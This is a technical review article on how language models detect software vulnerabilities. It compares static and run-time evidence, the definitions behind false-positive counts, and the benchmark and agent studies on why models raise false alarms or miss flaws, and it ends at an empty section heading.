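# Static and Dynamic Evidence in Vulnerability Detection by Language Models

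## Static evidence, run-time evidence and what counts as a false positive

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program's design or code that lets someone break the rules the program should enforce, for instance by reading another user's files or taking over the machine. Programmers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code, testing it and running automatic analysers over it, and they now also ask large language models to find them.

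Language models find real flaws, but they also report many things that turn out not to be flaws. Sorting one from the other is slow, skilled work. Reviewers can use static evidence, which comes from reading the code, and run-time evidence, which comes from executing it and watching what happens.

A finding is a claim, by a model or a tool, that a named piece of code has a security flaw. Two public catalogues supply much of the vocabulary for findings. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as CWE-787, which covers writing outside the bounds of a buffer, the stretch of memory a program sets aside for some piece of data. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) records individual known flaws in particular products, each under its own number. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), on a tool trial run by the US National Institute of Standards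 and Technology (NIST), defines a weakness as a defect that may or may not lead to a vulnerability. Much of the disagreement over false positives is about whether to count a finding that identifies a real weakness but not a vulnerability.

### Reading code and running it

Static analysis examines a program without executing it, while dynamic analysis executes the program and observes the result. *Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) describes the trade-off between them, which has not changed much since.

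A static analyser has to cover every input the program might receive and every environment it might run in. There are usually far too many possible states to follow one by one, so the analyser uses a simplified model of them. If a variable holds the number 17 when the program runs, the model may record only that it holds a whole number. This makes the analysis manageable but less precise. Ernst gives the example of a function that returns the absolute value of its argument. A cautious analysis might establish only that the function returns a non-negative value, or just that it returns a number. Both statements are true, but either may be too weak to be useful.

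Dynamic analysis needs no such simplification, because the actual values are there to inspect. Some questions that are very hard to answer from the program text become trivial. When Ernst wrote, static analysis could not always determine precisely whether two pointers refer to the same memory, whereas a running program can compare the two addresses. The weakness of dynamic analysis is that a run only shows how the program behaves on the inputs somebody tried. Ernst warns that it can be difficult to tell whether an observed property holds for the program in general or only for the test suite.

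In an invented example, a function copies *n* bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking *n*, but every caller first limits *n* to 32. An analyser that treats *n* as any whole number will include executions in which *n* is 100 and warn about an overflow that cannot happen, which is a false positive. If someone adds a rarely used caller that omits the limit, the same warning becomes correct, but a tester who runs the program on ordinary inputs may never reach that caller and so miss the overflow.

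Let R be the set of states the program can reach, A the set that a cautious static analysis computes, and T the set that the tests visit. Then T ⊆ R ⊆ A, because the analysis over-approximates the program's behaviour and testing under-approximates it. *Checkification* (2025), a paper on testing static analysers, uses this relation to catch their mistakes, since a state that occurs in a run but lies outside A proves the analysis wrong.

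For security, the states that matter are the bad ones, in which something forbidden happens. If A, the set of states that static analysis considers possible, contains no bad state, the program is free of that kind of flaw. If T, the set of states reached in testing, contains one, the flaw is real. When A contains a bad state and T does not, as with a finding nobody has yet reproduced, a reviewer cannot tell from these results whether the static warning is a false alarm or the tests missed the input that triggers the flaw.

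The same static analysis tool can both raise false alarms and miss real bugs. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) calls an analysis "sound" if it covers all possible executions, and such an analysis also produces spurious warnings about executions that are harmless or impossible. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) explains that makers of industrial bug-finders deliberately accept some missed errors to keep false alarms low, while makers of verification tools accept more false alarms to avoid missing errors. Ernst notes that popular static techniques also leave out some executions, for instance by assuming that each loop runs once or not at all. Over-approximation is therefore only a tendency of careful static analysis. Testing has a firmer limit, because unless testers try every input, they can show that bugs exist but never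 that none remain, a point *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* credits to Edsger Dijkstra.

Testers can check a finding by execution using a proof of concept, which is an input or small program meant to trigger the claimed flaw. An oracle is the rule that decides from the program's behaviour whether the flaw occurred. A crash is the most obvious oracle, but many memory errors leave the program running, so testers often build the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that reports memory errors and similar faults as they happen. Ernst describes an early tool of this sort, Purify, which gave every byte of memory a two-bit code (unallocated, uninitialised or initialised) and checked the code at each access. LCLint, another tool of the period, applied essentially the same rules to the source text without running the program. The two approaches can therefore share a definition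 of an error and differ in whether a violation was observed or inferred to be possible.

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes, usually with no particular finding in mind. A run-time check executes the code to see whether the behaviour claimed in one finding occurs. If it does not occur, the finding is "not reproduced", but the flaw may still exist, as argued above.

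### The language model as a third kind of reader

Language models fit neither half of this scheme neatly. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published work into models that help with static analysis, models that help with dynamic analysis, and hybrids. But a model that only reads a function and gives a verdict does not compute a set of reachable states, so its verdict carries no guarantee in either direction. It can warn about an impossible execution and overlook a real one in the same function. The false alarms have enough different causes to need separate treatment.

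The amount of code a model can read has also grown. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many earlier detectors gave the model a single function or a small fragment and asked whether it was vulnerable. Newer ones combine a model with conventional analysis to cover whole projects, for example by having the model trace data from function to function or write rules for an existing analyser. General coding agents can also search a repository and run commands. An agent can suspect a vulnerability from reading the code, write a proof of concept, run it and read the output. The same model can therefore give either a static judgement (a verdict reached without running the code) or a verdict informed by a run.

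A model can answer the same security question much more accurately from an execution trace than from source code. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave models either the source code or a trace, which records one run's inputs, return values, exceptions and side effects. The cases came from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 programming tasks with known answers. Given source code, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time and flagged 50% of the secure cases as insecure. Given traces, it was right 88% of the time and flagged 24% of the secure cases. Its detection of insecure cases rose from 72% to nearly 100%.

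Le and colleagues attribute the gap to the scope of the question. A reader of source code has to consider many possible executions, while a reader of a trace only has to decide whether one execution broke a rule. That seems right, but the comparison favors run-time evidence in one respect, because the benchmark supplied the inputs. A reviewer with a new finding has to come up with an input that exposes the flaw, and may fail. The benefit also varied by model. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read traces, its false alarm rate fell from 37% to under 4%, but its detection rate for insecure cases also fell, from 73% to 71%.

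### Three things people call a false positive

All of these percentages depend on which findings people judged to be false, and people use "false" in at least three senses. The function with the 64-byte buffer can illustrate each.

A false positive, in the plainest sense, is a report of a defect that does not exist. For example, the model reports that the function never checks *n*, but the function does check it, on a line that the model overlooked or misread.

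A report can also describe a real defect that no attacker can reach. For example, a function may not check *n*, but every caller limits *n* before calling it. Many reviewers would call this report false, since nobody can exploit the defect today. A cautious maintainer might add the check anyway, because a future caller may not limit *n*.

A defect may also be real and possible to trigger but have no security consequences. For example, perhaps only the user who owns the machine and all its data can supply an oversized *n*, and doing so only stops that user's own program. This is a bug and may deserve a fix, but it lets nobody do anything they could not already do.

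Suppose a model returns 20 findings, of which 5 describe defects that do not exist, 4 describe real defects that no attacker can reach, 7 describe bugs with no security consequence, and 4 describe vulnerabilities. Precision, the share of findings that are real, then depends on which of these categories the evaluator counts as real.

| What the reviewer counts as false | Findings accepted | Findings rejected | Precision |
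|---|---|---|---|
| Only defects that do not exist | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Also defects no attacker can reach | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| Also bugs without security consequence | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The strictest line in the table matches the usual meaning of a false positive, a finding that is not a real security flaw. The NIST trial uses a less strict line, nearer the top. Delaitre and colleagues count a report as a false positive when the flagged code contains no weakness, so a report of a weakness that leads to no vulnerability is not a false positive. Precision in such a trial therefore measures something different from the rate at which a software maintainer rejects reports, even when both are described in terms of false positives.

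Review by a project's maintainers can greatly reduce the number of vulnerabilities credited to a model. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely installed program and code library for transferring data over networks. In May 2026 he received a report on curl's source code, produced with Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the curl security team spent some hours on the five and kept one, of low severity. The team judged another to be "just a bug" and the other three to be false positives because curl's documentation already described those shortcomings.

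Precision was one in five by the team's standard, or two in five if the plain bug counts as a success. A reviewer who asked only whether the code behaves as the report claims might have accepted all five findings, since the documentation presumably describes what the code does. Stenberg also shifts between standards in his post, without inconsistency. He writes that the report as a whole contained barely any false positives, but it described about twenty bugs, most of them not presented as vulnerabilities.

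Benchmarks have the same problem. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which also promotes its authors' own specialised model, states that a significant portion of models' findings concern issues with no impact, intended behaviour or purely theoretical weaknesses. Such findings inflate the apparent detection rate and give a security team nothing to act on. Running the code does not automatically remove them. A proof of concept that calls the copying function directly with *n* set to 100 will overflow the buffer and trigger a sanitizer error, whether or not an attacker could cause that call.

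### Why live code has no false-positive rate

Once a reviewer has chosen a definition, the usual measures are calculated from four counts: true positives (TP, flawed code that the tool reported), false positives (FP, sound code that it reported), false negatives (FN, flawed code that it did not report) and true negatives (TN, sound code that it did not report).

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of findings that are real flaws.
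- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real flaws that the tool finds.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of sound code that the tool wrongly reports.
- False discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP), the share of findings that are wrong, which is one minus precision.

The false-positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because "30% false positives" could mean either. Both start from the number of false positives, but the false-positive rate divides it by all the sound code, and the false discovery rate divides it by all the findings.

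On a live codebase, reviewers examine only what the tool reported, so the numbers of true negatives, false negatives and sound places are all unknown. There is also no agreed unit to count. NIST uses "site" for a place in a program where some operation happens, such as a single access to a buffer. One function may contain dozens of sites, and a project-wide finding may involve several functions. If flaws are rare and the tool gives one verdict per function, dividing the number of false findings by the total number of functions gives a fair estimate of the false-positive rate. This does not work for a tool that scans whole projects, because it does not give one verdict per function.

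In an earlier NIST paper, *Evaluating Bug Finders*, Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues (2015) list three properties of an ideal test set: enough code for meaningful statistics, a known answer for every place in the code, and a resemblance to real software. Test sets with any two of these are available, but the researchers know of none with all three. Production software is large and realistic, but not all of its flaws are known, so an evaluator can compute precision by checking the findings but can't compute recall. Sets of small generated programs with planted flaws provide enough code and known answers to compute both, but are less realistic. The difference matters in practice, as the same tools generally had higher precision on generated Java programs than on two production ones.

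Li and colleagues therefore used two test beds. They measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities, and on 24 active open-source projects they measured only how many of the reports were wrong. Of 6,442 sampled warnings, 5,896 were false, or about 92%. That total pools eleven detectors, some built on language models and some conventional, so readers can infer little from it about any single tool. OpenAI's Codex labeled the warnings, and people checked samples of the labels. The lowest overall false discovery rate was 9% for C and C++ code and 32% for Java. Other figures of this type come from developers' own records, and they too cover only findings that somebody examined. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms had confirmed 94% of reviewed findings as valid by November 2026.

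### How rare flaws swamp a good reader

Precision also depends heavily on how common flaws are in the code. Suppose a codebase has 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a reader, human or machine, has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The reader finds 8 of the 10 flawed functions but also reports about 50 of the 990 sound ones. Of its roughly 58 findings, 8 are real, a precision of about 14%.

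The reader returns 50 false findings because so many of the functions are sound, not because it performs badly. In a codebase where 100 of the 1,000 functions are flawed, the same reader returns 80 true findings and 45 false ones, a precision of 64%. If half the functions are flawed, its precision is 94%.

Roughly half the samples in many benchmarks are flawed, since these benchmarks often pair each flawed program with its repaired version. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues point out that on such a set a tool could report every place as flawed and still reach a precision of 50%. The specialised model in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* scored a precision of 90% with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. Its published scores imply a recall of about 84% and a test set in which about half the samples were flawed. With the same recall and false-positive rate on the invented codebase with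 10 flawed functions in 1,000, the model would return about 8 true findings and 96 false ones, a precision of 8%. Four general-purpose models in the same test called between 60% and 69% of all samples vulnerable, so they would presumably do worse.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the problem. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the example of 100 pieces of code, one of which has a flaw. A model that calls them all secure is 99% accurate but misses that flaw.

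In the example with 10 flawed functions, a run-time check might confirm 75% of the true findings and, through some fault in the test or its oracle, 2% of the false ones. That would leave 6 of the 8 true findings and 1 of the 50 false ones. The reviewer would have 7 findings to deal with instead of 58, and precision would rise from 14% to about 86%. Recall would fall from 80% to 60%, because 2 real flaws would not reproduce.

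Those 2 flaws now make up about 4% of the roughly 51 unconfirmed findings. That is four times the rate of flaws in the codebase as a whole, so the unconfirmed findings are still a better place to look than functions picked at random. The gain in precision depends heavily on the check wrongly confirming only 2% of the false findings. If that rate were 10%, the check would confirm 5 false findings along with the 6 real ones, and precision would be about 55%.

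## Why models raise false alarms when they only read code

The reader in the last example wrongly flagged 5% of sound functions, a rate chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Actual models raise false alarms for identifiable reasons, and many of these reasons involve facts missing from the code the model is given.

### What the text shows and what it leaves out

A model can trace a value through a function's code from the parameter to the line that uses it, and can detect that no line in between checks it. It can also make a reasonable guess at what the programmer intended, which conventional analysers cannot easily do. If nineteen handlers in a web application check that a record belongs to the user requesting it and a twentieth does not, the model can infer from the pattern that the omission is probably a mistake. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that models seldom misread local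 facts like these and more often draw the wrong conclusions from them.

Whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code elsewhere. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives an example from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices. One function divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if that parameter is zero. This is a flaw only if a caller can pass zero. In this case one could, and the flaw has a CVE number.

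The guarantee may also come from the functions that the code calls. When the analyser CodeQL scanned gpac, a multimedia project, it produced 6,345 warnings about pointers that might be null (pointing to nothing). Li and colleagues traced 4,827 of them to callers that skip the null check because, by project convention, certain functions always return a valid pointer. CodeQL is not a language model, but a language model given only the callers would lack the same information.

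Cleanup can also happen in another function. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported a memory leak in a Linux kernel function that can return early without releasing memory it has allocated. The report was a false alarm because the caller detects the failure and releases the memory.

Models can also raise false alarms by overlooking build configuration. The text editor Vim has two functions with the same name and parameters, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and no build contains both. A model matched the first of two consecutive calls to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version, so it reasoned about a sequence of events that cannot happen in any build of Vim.

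Dependency versions cause the same difficulty. Suppose a program passes uploaded files to a parsing library whose older releases crash on oversized files and whose newer releases reject them. The program's own source is the same with either release. Memory state is harder still, because whether a pointer still refers to live memory can depend on which of two threads ran first. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a real function with this problem. The fix looks trivial, but nobody could recognise the flaw without knowing what else runs at the same time.

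Two studies suggest that a function's own code is often not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues examined functions from the most widely used datasets and concluded that this was true of more than 90% of them, whether labeled vulnerable or secure. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports that 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (72%) could not be judged without outside evidence. In 60% of those 99 cases the missing evidence was in a function that the flawed one calls, in 19% it was a check made by a caller, and the rest involved types, constants or earlier steps in the data's path. The judge in that study was a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was given a summary of the confirmed defect. A reader without that summary would probably need outside evidence more often.

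Much of the missing information, such as callers, called functions and build files, is in the repository. But *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* reports that simply adding the surrounding code to what the model reads does not solve the problem. Other information may not be in any source file, such as the library version on a particular server, the settings its administrator chose and the timing of its threads.

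### What goes wrong when a tool scans a whole project

In the project-scale study that found 92% of warnings to be false, Li and colleagues also sorted false warnings by cause. The first version, from January 2026, covered five specialised detectors built on language models and two conventional analysers. For that version, two researchers classified 363 false warnings by hand. The enlarged version adds two more analysers and two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The scanned code includes parts of the Linux kernel, Vim and the Jenkins build server. The flaws span eight CWE types, including memory leaks and cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in other users' browsers).

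The share of warnings that are false varies widely between tools. IRIS uses a model to identify which functions in a Java project receive untrusted data and which do something dangerous with it, then has CodeQL search for paths from the first group to the second. Of its sampled warnings, 98% were false with GPT-4 as the model and 79% with GPT-5.4. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, reported 131 warnings, of which 103 were false. Codex, running GPT-5.4, reported 44, of which 9 were false.

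Codex's 9% false discovery rate on C and C++ code comes from only 2 false warnings out of 22, so another scan could easily give a different figure. Codex also labeled the warnings as true or false, including its own. This is probably a smaller problem than it sounds, because the researchers checked up to five true and five false labels for every tool on every project, which should have covered most of Codex's 22 warnings.

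Both agents could run commands as well as read code, but in the sessions Li and colleagues describe, they mostly searched and opened files. Codex used about 32 tool calls for each warning it reported and Claude Code about 21. Li and colleagues think Codex's extra tool calls help explain the gap in accuracy. This is plausible, but the agents also ran different models.

The researchers developed categories of causes by hand and had Codex apply them to all the false warnings. People agreed with Codex in 88% of the 425 cases they checked. The shares for tools built on language models are calculated here from the study's counts and include both coding agents.

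| Cause of the false warning | All 11 tools | Tools built on language models | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated a harmless place in the code as security-relevant | 63% | 75% | 42% |
| Did not follow the data across functions or files | 15% | 8% | 19% |
| Overlooked a check, cleanup or initialisation on the path | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| Followed a path that the program's structure rules out | 7% | 5% | 15% |
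| Other | 6% | 3% | 6% |

In the largest category, the model misidentifies what a piece of code is. In a Linux sound driver, one detector mistook a one-byte number named `new` for a pointer to freshly allocated memory, as the word would suggest in C++, and warned that it might be null. IRIS wrongly classified Java's `Map.put`, which stores a value in a table in memory, as a dangerous operation. Programs call `Map.put` constantly, so this single label can produce many warnings.

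That multiplication makes the 63% an unreliable measure of how models reason. One combination, IRIS with GPT-4, supplied 1,640 of the 3,734 warnings in the category. The sorting rule also inflates the category, because each warning went into the first category that applied and this one came first. A warning that misidentified the place and also ignored the callers counts only in this category. In the January version, which had fewer tools and a smaller sample, the order was reversed, with failure to follow data across functions accounting for 37% of false warnings and misidentified places for 19%.

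The Claude Code column is probably more useful to anyone reviewing a coding agent's output. Just over half of Claude Code's false warnings came from context it did not follow, safeguards it overlooked or paths that could not occur. The Linux and Vim examples illustrate these mistakes, and a reviewer can look for them by checking the callers, the path and the build.

### Semgrep's test on eleven web applications

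Errors also vary with the type of flaw. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test on 11 large, actively maintained Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. Semgrep has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of general agents because it sells a code scanner and related AI products. Its analyser is also one of the conventional tools in Li and colleagues' study. However, Semgrep published its counts, and its researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested most of the doubtful ones on running applications.

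Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, reported 330 findings, of which 46 (14%) were real vulnerabilities. Codex, running the smaller model o4-mini, reported 115, of which 21 (18%) were real. The remaining 86% and 82% are false discovery rates, though Semgrep calls them "false positive rates".

| Type of flaw | Claude Code, real findings | Codex, real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Access to another user's record by changing an identifier | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
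| Login or permission bypass | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| Tricking the server into making requests | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| User input that becomes part of a database command | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |

Semgrep's explanation is that the agents understood context but lost track of data as it passed through several functions and files. Finding database injection depends on that kind of tracking, and only 5% of Claude Code's reports of it were correct. Claude Code was most accurate at finding unauthorized access to other users' records, which depends more on noticing a missing permission check. That result is less reliable than it looks, though, because 10 of the 13 real findings came from a single application, where every such report was correct. In the other ten applications, only 3 of 49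 reports were correct.

Human readers had trouble with the same reports. Many of the findings about access to other users' records looked right at first, and only testing showed that some were false. Other reports gave sensible advice about code that was already safe, such as restructuring a database query that had no flaw. Semgrep counted these as false.

The prompt may have increased the number of false alarms. It told the agents that someone had already reported several vulnerabilities of a given type in the application and asked for all of them, which discouraged the answer "none". Results also varied between identical runs. Three runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped.

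Sonnet 4 and o4-mini are 2025 models, so Semgrep's percentages should not be applied to current models. In Li and colleagues' test, 35 of the 44 warnings from Codex with GPT-5.4 were real, or 80%. Five of its 6 cross-site scripting warnings were right, whereas all 28 of Codex's earlier ones had been wrong. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 improved much less, to 28 real warnings out of 131, or 21%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different languages, projects and prompts. Still, it suggests that a newer model alone does not fix the problem, and that an agent can achieve a low false discovery rate if it reports few vulnerabilities and checks each one carefully.

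### Testing a reader on the repaired version

None of these counts shows whether a model responds to the flaw itself or to code that merely looks risky. Code that manages memory manually looks risky even when it is correct. One way to separate the two is to show the model a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and give credit only if it flags the first and clears the second.

PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), made this test popular. It contains 6,968 vulnerable functions from the histories of open-source projects. A function counted as vulnerable if it was the only one that a security fix changed, or if the public description of the flaw identified it. These functions yielded 5,480 pairs in which the vulnerable and repaired versions share at least 80% of their text. The repair might be one added comparison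 or a changed buffer size.

A model can get a pair right, flag both versions, clear both versions, or get the pair backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, work out what would happen if a model ignored the code and flagged each function with a fixed probability *p*:

- right: *p*(1 − *p*)
- backwards: *p*(1 − *p*)
- both flagged: *p*²
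- both cleared: (1 − *p*)²

A model that guesses is as likely to get a pair backwards as to get it right, so the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets backwards is zero whatever the value of *p*. Cichoń and Dmitruk call this difference the net score. It also equals the model's recall minus its false-positive rate on the repaired versions, because pairs in which the model flags both versions add equally to both rates.

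F1, the usual summary score, behaves very differently. It combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which for the guessing model on a balanced set equals 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*). This rises steadily with *p* and reaches 0.67 when the model flags everything, so a model can raise its F1 just by flagging more code. The following results are for 1,000 pairs drawn from PrimeVul and other sources.

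| Model | Right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Backwards | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every function | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 3% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have similar F1 scores, and neither scores better than a rule that flags every function. However, GPT-5.2 flagged about 84% of the repaired functions, while Grok 4.3 flagged about 57%. GPT-5.2 rarely gave different answers for the two functions in a pair, the vulnerable version and the repaired one, but when it did, it was usually right. It was not simply guessing, because it got only 2% of pairs backwards, whereas random guessing at the same flagging rate would get about 10% right and 10% backwards.

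Early results were poor. In 2024, GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, correctly labeled both functions in 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs, which each contain a vulnerable function and its patched version. Smaller models trained for the task did worse, mostly because they labeled both versions safe. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PrimeVul's examples, got 2.3% of pairs right and labeled both versions safe in 88%.

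Later models have improved little. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, the seven models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested scored between 7% and 18%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 9% and GPT-5.2 at 8%. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (October 2026) ran two published detectors that take a model through several steps of analysis. With three recent open models, the detectors got between 13% and 26% of PrimeVul's pairs right. The best combination, the detector VulTriage with GLM-5.3-Flash, still flagged 46% of the repaired functions.

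Two reported scores are far higher. Cichoń and Dmitruk mention a system of several cooperating models that reached 64% on PrimeVul pairs after first describing how the code should behave. This may be a real advantage, since the description supplies some of the information missing from the function's text. *TREAT* (2025) reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1, which is so far from every later result, including those of stronger models, that a difference in the test setup seems the most likely explanation.

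A repaired function is close to the hardest sound code to test a model on, because it is one small edit away from a real flaw. The low scores therefore do not mean that these models would flag half the functions in an ordinary project. Some pairs may also be impossible to judge from the functions alone, if Risse and colleagues are right about how much depends on callers. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on the same pairs, so it is unclear how far 18% falls short of what is possible.

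There is some evidence that models' internal activity contains more information about vulnerabilities than their verdicts reflect. Lbath and Amini tested this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Their probe reached 60% accuracy on PrimeVul's test functions with GLM-5.3-Flash, and across the three open models it beat direct verdicts on the same input by 7 to 9 percentage points. Cichoń and Dmitruk found a similar gap but advise caution because repairs usually add code. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable would do very well without any understanding of the code. Their probe still ranked 78% of pairs correctly when the two versions had nearly the same length, but this fell to about 55%, close to chance, when the repair removed code, so the probe had probably learned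 in part what a typical repair looks like.

### When reading clears a real flaw

A model that only reads code can also miss real vulnerabilities. In the table of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged both versions safe 27% of the time and Qwen3-Coder 45% of the time, missing the vulnerability in each of those pairs. Keeping false alarms very low can make this much worse. On PrimeVul, StarCoder2 missed about 90% of vulnerable functions when its threshold was set to flag at most 0.5% of safe ones.

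The gaps in knowledge that cause false alarms also cause models to miss real flaws. Li and colleagues gave both coding agents 110 known flaws in C and C++ code, and each agent found about 60%. One flaw they missed was a memory leak in which a function returns early without releasing a message object. The project allocates such objects with its own function, `nlmsg_new`, in a file of more than 17,000 lines, and neither agent's searches identified that function as allocating memory. When the researchers supplied a complete list of the functions that allocate and release memory, Codex found 45 of the 50 known leaks instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40.

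A model may also examine the right code and then accept a bad reason to dismiss the problem. Liu and Gao tested this with 916 pairs from PrimeVul and eleven model configurations. They gave the models notes from an analyser alongside each function and deliberately made some of the notes false. In some false notes, they reported that a missing check was present. In others, they reported that a check was missing from a repaired function that had it.

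The false assurances did more damage than the false warnings. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for DeepSeek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. The false warnings never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because models that read one tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Liu and Gao's models were apparently less likely to look for a check when a note indicated that it was there.

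Even accurate notes could push a model towards "safe". In a small preliminary experiment on 30 pairs, DeepSeek-chat judged 10 correctly with no notes and 11 with the analyser's facts added. When Liu and Gao presented the same facts as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it called more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. They also found several answers in which it had reached the correct verdict by itself and then dropped it to follow a note.

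## Re-checking findings without running the code

A reviewer who doubts a finding can ask a model to read the code again before anyone tries to run it. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that staff at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, spend 10 to 20 minutes checking each warning from the company's static analyser. Language models judged such warnings in 2 seconds to 2 minutes each, for at most 12 cents. Running the code usually takes more effort, because somebody has to build the program and find an input that triggers the flaw. The effort is worthwhile only if running the code answers questions that a second reading gets wrong.

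A second reading acts as a filter that keeps a share *r* of the real findings and a share *f* of the false ones, so it multiplies the ratio of real to false findings by *r*/*f*. The run-time check in the earlier invented example kept 75% of the real findings and 2% of the false ones, which multiplies the ratio by 37.5. A filter that keeps 90% of both kinds shortens the list, but it loses a tenth of the real flaws and leaves precision unchanged.

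### When a model reviews its own findings

The simplest way to re-check a finding is to ask the model that made it. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of a model and the agent software that drives it on one production codebase, a gateway that passes requests to AI models. They scanned about 150 TypeScript files and withheld the project's name because some of the flaws were still unpatched. None of the flaws was public when they ran the scan, so the models could not have memorised descriptions of them.

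Each model searched for flaws and then, in a separate session, re-read every finding and judged whether it was real. It could not run the code in either session. A model from a different family then read each remaining finding that was not already on the study's list, and the finding counted as confirmed only if a proof of concept reproduced it on an isolated copy of the code.

After models reviewed their own security findings, the share counted as wrong ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for Minimax-M3, averaged over two runs. These false discovery rates also count a finding as wrong if the review could not settle it or if something blocked the proof of concept. They depend on both how well a model searches and how strictly it judges its own work.

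Twelve of the models rejected 1,232 of their own reports on re-reading them. Galea Curmi and Wilde sent these reports through a later review, which judged 680 real, 541 false and 11 uncertain, so a rejected report was more likely to be real than false.

That count overstates the loss, because a model often reports the same flaw several times. If a model files three correct reports about one unchecked web address and rejects two of them, the count includes two lost reports, but the flaw is still on the model's list. After the researchers merged reports of the same flaw within each run, the 24 runs had kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and lost 455, or about 10%. These totals include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and they count a flaw once for every run that found it. The loss is modest compared with the variation between runs. On average, a single run found 68% to 91% of the confirmed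 security flaws that the same model found over two runs.

The benefit of self-review was also modest. The published rates for these 12 models imply that self-review removed 541 false reports but left roughly 700 wrong or unresolved findings. On those figures, it kept about 90% of the real findings and more than half of the false ones, which improved the ratio of real to false findings by a factor of about 1.6. The true factor may be lower, because the 541 probably include duplicates too.

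The models differed widely in how strict they were. The table gives five of the 12.

| Model | Wrong share of security findings after self-review | Reports not kept | Of those, real | Share of real flaws kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.9% | 9 | 6 | 98% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8.6% | 9 | 9 | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 | 15.0% | 184 | 108 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.1% | 209 | 86 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August release) | 5.5% | 100 | 66 | 77% |

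DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest share of wrong findings, but partly by discarding more than a fifth of the real flaws it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost as low a share and discarded under 2% of its real flaws. The final lists alone would make the two models look equally good at reviewing. DeepSeek V4 Flash reviewed its findings strictly, but 30% of the security findings it kept were wrong.

The rejected reports also contained 27 real defects missing from the study's list of confirmed ones. All 27 passed the independent reading. A proof of concept reproduced each one, and a separate run of the proof provided a further check. The final list covers 1,091 distinct candidates, of which the review confirmed 841, rejected 243 and left 7 uncertain. These totals combine the second model's reading with the proofs of concept, so they do not show how many findings the proofs alone removed. Galea Curmi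 and Wilde caution that maintainers may regard some confirmed flaws as an accepted risk, or may already block them with protections outside the code.

Having a different model judge the findings keeps a model from judging its own work, but the written report can still mislead the judge. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a finding may contain an invented location or precondition, which is hard to spot without checking the repository. Its pipeline therefore has a coding agent trace the claimed path through the code and, where possible, run a proof of concept.

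### Filtering the warnings of a static analyser

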